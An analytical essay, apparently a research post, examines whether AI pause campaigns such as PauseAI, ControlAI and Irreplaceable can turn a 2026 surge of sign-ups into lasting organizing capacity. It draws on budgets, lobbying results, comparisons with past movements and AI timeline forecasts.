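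Team Human's *#TeamHuman* relied on the existing audiences of its leaders, online video creators whose channels, including the science channel Kurzgesagt, had more than 300 million subscribers between them. The creators asked followers to endorse a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The form also asked for a postal code so that a signature could go to the signer's own representative, which makes supporters easier for a politician to count. Signing doesn't make supporters members of any organization, although the page offered them a list of further steps.

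Irreplaceable asked more of people as its walkout approached. In the September version of its page, it invited them to sign a demand or join the walkout, and in a later version it invited them to host one. Hosts have to choose a place, publicize the event and look after whoever comes, so they develop skills that people who only sign do not. The later version also listed 22 partner organizations, up from 18, and some of them probably supplied hosts.

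### How many stayed

As of early December, no campaign appears to have published how many of the people who joined in September had attended a meeting, taken on a role, or stayed active, and there is little indirect evidence.

Turnout at PauseAI UK's November march doesn't show how many of its September recruits the group kept. If "tens of thousands" of recruits means 20,000 to 90,000 people, a crowd of 1,000 would equal between 1% and 5% of them. But some marchers had belonged to the group for years, and others may have come with friends and never signed up. Many of the recruits live far from London and might have written to their member of Parliament instead.

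The October walkout is slightly better evidence that people took on responsibility, because each of the roughly 50 sites needed at least one host. Jeremy Ornstein, who led the rally outside OpenAI, was already an organizer with Irreplaceable, so his role doesn't show that a newcomer became a leader. KQED does not report who ran the other sites. If half of the hosts were new to the cause, the surge would have produced about 25 people willing to run an event. That would be a good start for a two-month-old group, but a small number given how much attention the surge drew.

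By late November, some campaigners evidently thought that many worried people still had nothing suitable to join. Grace's proposal for Firebell included a private forum and perhaps leaderboards showing who had recruited the most members. These features could keep people in touch after news coverage faded. But a leaderboard would reward members for signing people up, and someone could top it without helping any recruit do more than join.

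### PauseAI's money

PauseAI was less able to absorb a surge than its reputation might suggest. It has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, an average of under $200,000 a year, while active in more than fifteen countries. It was already struggling to take in new volunteers before September, though da Rui and Fournes note that some chapters had spare capacity.

They set out what different budgets would buy:

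| Annual budget | What PauseAI would do with it |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep the executive team and hold two PauseCons a year, at their existing size |
| About $1 million | Hire two regional organizers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising; enlarge PauseCon; help start new chapters |
| About $3.5 million | Employ five regional organizers and a content team, run paid advertising campaigns, and increase chapter funding about tenfold |

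The lowest budget would have kept PauseAI open without letting it train many more people. To hold the mass trainings the Englers recommend, it needed something closer to the second budget, and it needed the money before September. Hiring takes months, and a regional organizer who starts in January is too late to greet people when they sign up in September.

Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. He was raising money when he wrote this, and PauseAI has never had a budget large enough to test his prediction. It has done a lot with very little money, but a group that spends small grants well may find it much harder to manage a large staff.

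The money was due to run out in October, but no public accounts cover the period, so it is unclear what happened. PauseAI UK held its largest march in November, so the British group was still active. But PauseAI's chapters were becoming separate legal entities that raised their own funds, so the march doesn't show that the central organization had found a new grant. In late November, Gates, who was appealing for donations to grassroots groups, thought more money would help if it came within weeks, not months.

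The surge could have eased the shortage if new supporters had donated. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run before September. If 30,000 people signed up and 2% of them gave £10 a month, it would receive £72,000 a year, nearly three-quarters of that running cost. If they gave as rarely as members of the Save Darfur Cause on Facebook, where about one in 400 ever donated, 72 people would give less than £9,000 a year in total at the same monthly rate. PauseAI France has paying members and already has staff on its own payroll, so supporters can partly fund a chapter. No figure has been published for donations to any PauseAI group after the surge.

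### Irreplaceable's organizers and plan

Irreplaceable had been public for only about a month when the surge began, but its founders were experienced campaigners. They could call on people who already knew how to get a permit, train a host or run a phone bank. One of its partners, the Women's March, had seen firsthand how a movement can shrink after an enormous first day.

Irreplaceable also adapted quickly. In August it had three demands, which it called a say, a stake and a slowdown: public control over how companies use AI, an economy that works for everyone, and a stop to systems that threaten human existence. By late September it had put "Freeze AI Now" at the front of its campaign. It built a national event around one of its existing demands within weeks, which shows some of the readiness the Englers describe.

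Even experienced organizers may not keep the people a surge brings, because they can follow up with only so many. Irreplaceable has not published its staff size, so we can't compare it with the number of people who joined the walkout. Its supporters also came for many reasons. Outside OpenAI, KQED reported signs about data centers' water use as well as the power of technology companies. People who joined over water may stay for a local campaign against a data center but leave if the group focuses on superintelligence.

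Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims to have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. In 2026 the group wants to recruit millions of people by starting from complaints they already have, such as layoffs and electricity bills. In 2027 it intends to bring unions, parents, faith leaders and other groups together to agree on a federal agenda. It will then ask every politician in the 2028 elections to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown, and press a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days of taking office in 2029.

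This is the kind of shared plan the Englers recommend, since a new supporter can see how a meeting this month might lead to a law. It also uses elections as deadlines, as the groups of 2017 did. But it doesn't describe how Irreplaceable will train newcomers or what a local group should do between national events. The groups that formed around the Women's March had a fight over health care within weeks and an election the following year. Under this plan, someone who hosted a walkout in October 2026 would have to stay involved until 2028 before they had candidates to question.

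## Do AI pause groups have the same weaknesses? The argument tested

Someone who expects the AI pause campaigns to falter as Occupy did, and who thinks more organizing would prevent it, has to accept five premises:

1. The campaigns are digitally networked in the relevant sense, meaning that online tools do work that organizations used to do.
2. They grew quickly by skipping the slow work that builds capacity.
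3. Their lack of capacity limits them more than any other cause does.
4. They cannot win a pause without this capacity.
5. They have time to build it.

The argument depends on all five. Even if the campaigns have a serious weakness, they could be right not to fix it, because officials might agree to a pause without a movement, or powerful AI might arrive before the new organizers are ready.

### How digital the campaigns are

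PauseAI recruits like a networked movement. Joep Meindertsma started it on a Discord server, found its first members online and held weekly group calls. National chapters later began the same way, often with a single volunteer who was new to campaigning.

The movements Tufekci studied also let whoever turned up make decisions. PauseAI resembles them less in this respect, since it now has a paid executive and a charter. Even the weekly calls count against the premise, because people gain network internalities by doing slow work together, and Tufekci's argument doesn't require them to be in the same room. Ten people who plan letters and flyers on a call every week for a year should learn a good deal about whom to trust.

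ControlAI hardly fits the premise. It had 9 to 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, and they could keep briefing politicians even if the group lost its mailing list. Irreplaceable gathers supporters through a web page, but it has been able to call on unions and older campaign groups from the start. The premise accurately describes how most supporters arrive, but it is mostly wrong about how the groups make decisions.

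### Three slow years before the surge

PauseAI took nearly three years to grow from a handful of people at its first protest to about 300 marchers in London, half of whom came through another group. Da Rui and Fournes describe the early growth as "a bit of a random walk". By the first training conference, in 2025, some volunteers had already run a small organization for half a year, while others still found it awkward to discuss AI risk with their families.

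Growth in Germany was slow too. PauseAI's rally in Berlin in mid-September 2026 was one of the first of its kind in the country, according to *PauseAI*, an article in the Lower Saxony newspaper Walsroder Zeitung. On 1 November, the day before the federal government's Digital Summit, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate to ask Germany to start negotiations on an international AI agreement. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) gives this attendance figure and lists 15 local groups. That is about six demonstrators per group, although many members live far from Berlin. The German chapter already has a structure but has not yet drawn a large crowd, unlike Occupy, which drew its crowd first and then had to invent a structure.

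Slow growth doesn't prove that a group used the time well. A group may stay small because it trains people carefully, or because few people want to join. PauseAI's loose early structure gave only some members regular practice in making decisions together. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the first team retreat produced no clear results.

The premise fits the period since September 2026 much better. Nearly everyone who signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign that month missed the calls and trainings that earlier volunteers went through. The group now has a small experienced core and a very large list of inexperienced supporters. Hong Kong's protesters managed a similar mix in 2019, but a much larger share of them had probably protested before.

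### Rival explanations for the small crowds

The danger can seem remote even to a specialist. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI's German chapter, was a computer science student ten or twelve years ago. He thought then that machines smarter than humans were possible but at least fifty years away. He also assumed nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared and he had worked with AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. At 30, he has given up his doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign.

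Most people have had no such experience. They know AI as a chatbot that helps with emails, and Walsroder Zeitung describes the fear of a superior machine as a niche worry. On this explanation, the crowds are small because the risk feels abstract, and better organizing would not help much until the risk felt concrete.

The insiders' warnings of September 2026 are a partial test of this explanation. They should have made the risk feel more real, and sign-ups jumped, but attendance at marches grew far less. So the abstractness of the risk may have limited how many people took an interest, while something else limited how many marched. A defender of the explanation could reply that a warning is still only words, and that a visible disaster would have a much larger effect.

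Da Rui and Fournes think people may also see the cause as something they would do for future generations. They expect it to grow faster once people see that it affects their own interests, so PauseAI's second international campaign began with the issue of jobs. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organizations, held demonstrations in three cities at once and collected more than seventy testimonies.

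Worried people may also stay quiet to avoid looking foolish. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares them to fund managers. Managers usually keep their clients if they lose money in the same year as everyone else, but not if they lose it alone. A lawyer or politician who speaks early about human extinction takes a similar risk. An established movement would reduce that risk, so this explanation partly supports the case for organizing.

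PauseAI's leaders mainly blame a lack of money for the group's weak organizing. If they're right, the weakness is still there, but the group needs a grant to hire organizers rather than the change in strategy it would need if it had neglected organizing out of habit.

Money and trained volunteers don't guarantee influence either. Greenpeace UK had at least 300 staff, and possibly more than 500, when it ran its Project Climate Vote. Its 2,500 trained volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors, and 223,737 people pledged to vote with the climate in mind. But candidates received only 10,315 emails, or about one for every 22 pledges. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Its writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, so they had some reason to choose examples that make mass campaigns look inefficient.

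Another explanation is the founders' social networks. Many people in AI safety came to it through technical research or university societies, and have few friends in unions, churches or neighborhood associations. If people mostly join movements through someone they know, as David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found in 1980, a founder whose friends are programmers will tend to recruit programmers.

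An experienced organizer founded the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in 2026 in an attempt to do better. Its members include an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Irreplaceable is a larger test, because its founders already had ties to such groups. It organized a national walkout within weeks, but the rally outside OpenAI was small. Ties seem to help a campaign find hosts quickly, but it's less clear that they increase turnout.

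Finally, a campaign can lose because its opponents are strong. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and undergo outside audits. Several AI companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have restricted developers much less than a pause would, so the pause campaigns might well lose even with far more capacity than they have.

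We can't rank these causes confidently, partly because several of them work by raising or lowering a campaign's capacity. Money pays for organizers, and a founder with friends in a union can borrow the union's phone bank. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that lack of capacity is one important limit. A campaign can also change its own capacity more easily than the strength of the AI industry.

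### The case for persuading officials directly

A movement may not need to reach millions of voters if it can persuade a few hundred officials to support a ban. ControlAI has tried this more thoroughly than anyone else. It began cold-contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no connections and about three staff to brief them. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. About half of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters agreed to sign.

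The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that the group deliberately raised awareness first and turned to prohibition once lawmakers understood the problem.

ControlAI has needed even fewer people for its work abroad. It says that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk.

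*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the British campaign with eight others. The table gives the three most useful here, with lawmakers per year calculated from the totals.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Per year | Main method | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Private briefings | A bill to ban superintelligence |
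| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | Pressure from constituents | Debate on the bill |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Public pressure and local referendums | A national referendum in 2016 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Letters from voters and a coalition of charities | The Climate Change Act 2008 |

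ControlAI won politicians' support quickly, especially since hardly any of them had heard of its issue when it started. The Big Ask won more support per year, but it had at least 120 staff, and most of its signatures were on a parliamentary motion that commits a member to very little.

The last column is less favorable to direct persuasion. Both campaigns that got what they wanted had public pressure behind them, including about 200,000 people who wrote to their member of Parliament for the Big Ask. But these are only two cases, and both had other advantages, such as the support the People's Pledge had from sympathetic newspapers and a large group of rebellious Conservative members.

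#### From signatures to a refusal

ControlAI's supporters turned to legislation in 2026. In March, eleven members of Parliament proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI models in an emergency. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as the leader of ControlAI's push. On 8 September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain and the United States were seeking a ban.

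ControlAI drafted the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour member Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time. More than 70 members of both houses then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

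PauseAI can explain this refusal. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a politician who agrees in private will back down when the industry objects, unless a visible movement holds them to their word. In addition, about half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster were members of the House of Lords, who never face an election. The rest made up roughly 7% of the House of Commons.

But another plausible explanation for the refusal is that ControlAI mostly briefed ordinary members of Parliament, who don't decide government policy, while the industry went to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and others who favored the technology, and about one with ControlAI. The campaign's failure may therefore have had more to do with whom it persuaded than with the limits of persuasion.

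ControlAI's experience also gives PauseAI reason to be cautious about emails, which were far less effective than meetings. Emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly produced only an estimated 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. They may still have helped indirectly by making politicians more willing to meet.

PauseAI itself has had some success with direct persuasion. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. After PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament, Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested adding conditional restrictions on development to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. There was no large constituency for a pause at the time.

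#### Getting a pause and keeping one

Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency demanding them, but argue that companies and governments have much stronger incentives to continue with AI. This seems right, since few companies stood to lose much from a halt to human cloning. An AI treaty would need to overcome objections from some of the world's richest firms and from governments that want the technology for their armies.

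A small number of leaders could still sign a pause agreement if they became frightened enough. AI companies' researchers and executives have probably frightened them more than any march has, and an accident could frighten them even more. None of this would require a movement with the kind of capacity Tufekci describes.

The premise is more convincing for the period after a pause is signed. Companies would have years to ask for exemptions, new leaders would take office, and the scare that led to the pause would fade. Voters who had organized around the issue could punish a government that gave way. A pause campaign might therefore need more capacity to keep a pause than to get one.

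### Who would end up controlling the movement

Others may also use the public support that campaigners build for their own goals. A reader of da Rui and Fournes' essay passed on an argument that campaigners are gathering a lot of political will without being especially skilled at politics, so more skilled actors are likely to take it over, and they may want something quite different from a pause.

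The reader cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from railroad companies. By one account, the railroads later used it to suppress competition. AI companies might do something similar by founding an industry body that claims to regulate them. If that body won a seat on the panel that approves AI research, the companies could block everyone else's research and continue their own. They could also get a treaty exemption for "safety research" that was really ordinary development.

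Even without a conspiracy, a campaign could drift from its original goal as it made allies. Artists might want limits on image generators, and environmentalists might want fewer data centers. A government could grant both requests while the most dangerous training runs went ahead.

PauseAI answers that its single precise demand keeps its supporters from being an undirected mass, because they can notice when someone has changed it. It says policy organizations such as ControlAI would check proposed laws for loopholes. Besides the revocable licence, the group has a code of conduct that everyone who joins signs, and it avoids siding with any party. It also hopes to teach members to be suspicious of companies that claim to have solved the problem. Public concern about AI is rising anyway, and PauseAI thinks unorganized people would be easier to capture.

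These safeguards protect PauseAI better than they protect its cause. A charter can stop a chapter from endorsing a sham regulator, but it can't stop a minister from announcing one, and politicians can claim credit for "pausing AI" without a licence. The last part of the answer is stronger. If people will be angry about AI whatever PauseAI does, leaving them unorganized won't protect them from skilled politicians.

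Another reader asked whether a captured regulator would be worse than no regulator, since fewer companies would be racing. It could be worse if the remaining companies became too powerful to stop or if a rival country took the lead. Most people in the discussion, including the reader who raised the objection, still favored campaigning for a halt.

Someone in the original conversation preferred private negotiation because outsiders find it harder to take over an effort they can't see. This favors ControlAI's method, although politicians persuaded in private also hear from lobbyists in private.

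The danger of capture also gives PauseAI a reason to organize people and not just mobilize them. People who have only clicked on links will probably accept a weak law if it is announced as a victory, while people who have spent a year explaining to politicians why training runs matter are more likely to read the exemptions.

### Whether there is time

Da Rui and Fournes hoped in mid-2026 to reach critical mass in two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Other campaigns have taken about as long. Friends of the Earth needed three and a half years to get its climate law. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) recounts that the nuclear freeze campaign, which pause campaigners often cite, went from a four-page proposal to about a million marchers in just over two years. But that campaign had churches and peace groups to work through.

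Some forecasters doubt that the pause campaigns have two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

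Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They used several methods to project when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They concluded that a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, was extremely urgent.

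Such forecasts can change quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. His model at the time gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. A model that missed by this much over three months could miss again in either direction, although its recent errors have put AI advances too late.

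Longer estimates leave much more time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed the forecasters of 2026, so many of them would probably give earlier dates now. But some people who worry about AI still think superintelligence could be decades away.

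We can compare these dates with a specific organizing goal. PauseAI UK's scenario of volunteers in every British constituency would need at least one trained organizer in each. Suppose that the number of organizers grows by a factor of 1.8 every half-year, as in the most favorable case worked out earlier. The group would then reach its goal on these dates:

| Organizers in December 2026 | One in each of 100 constituencies | One in each of all 650 |
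|---|---|---|
| 10 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 50 | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |
| 100 | Already possible | Mid-2028 |

None of the starting numbers describes the real group, and no campaign has yet shown that it can grow this fast. But even on these generous assumptions, a national network would be ready only after the date when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. A network in the 100 most closely contested constituencies might be ready in time if it started with fifty organizers. Whether that would be enough also depends on other countries, since Britain can't create an international treaty alone.

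A superhuman AI researcher would probably make a pause harder to achieve, though not immediately impossible, because companies would have more powerful systems to protect and governments might already depend on them. Da Rui and Fournes expect resistance to grow as AI becomes part of public infrastructure and the companies gain money and influence. The campaigns therefore face growing difficulty more than a fixed deadline, and even a modest slowdown in AI development would give them more time to organize.

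A campaigner who thinks there is a 60% chance that new organizers will come too late still has a reason to train them, because there is a 40% chance that they will come in time. They have an equally good reason to use the September sign-ups at once. Training volunteers to lobby partly serves both purposes. Someone who learns how to run a meeting with a member of Parliament in January can hold one in February and bring a newcomer who will lead the next.
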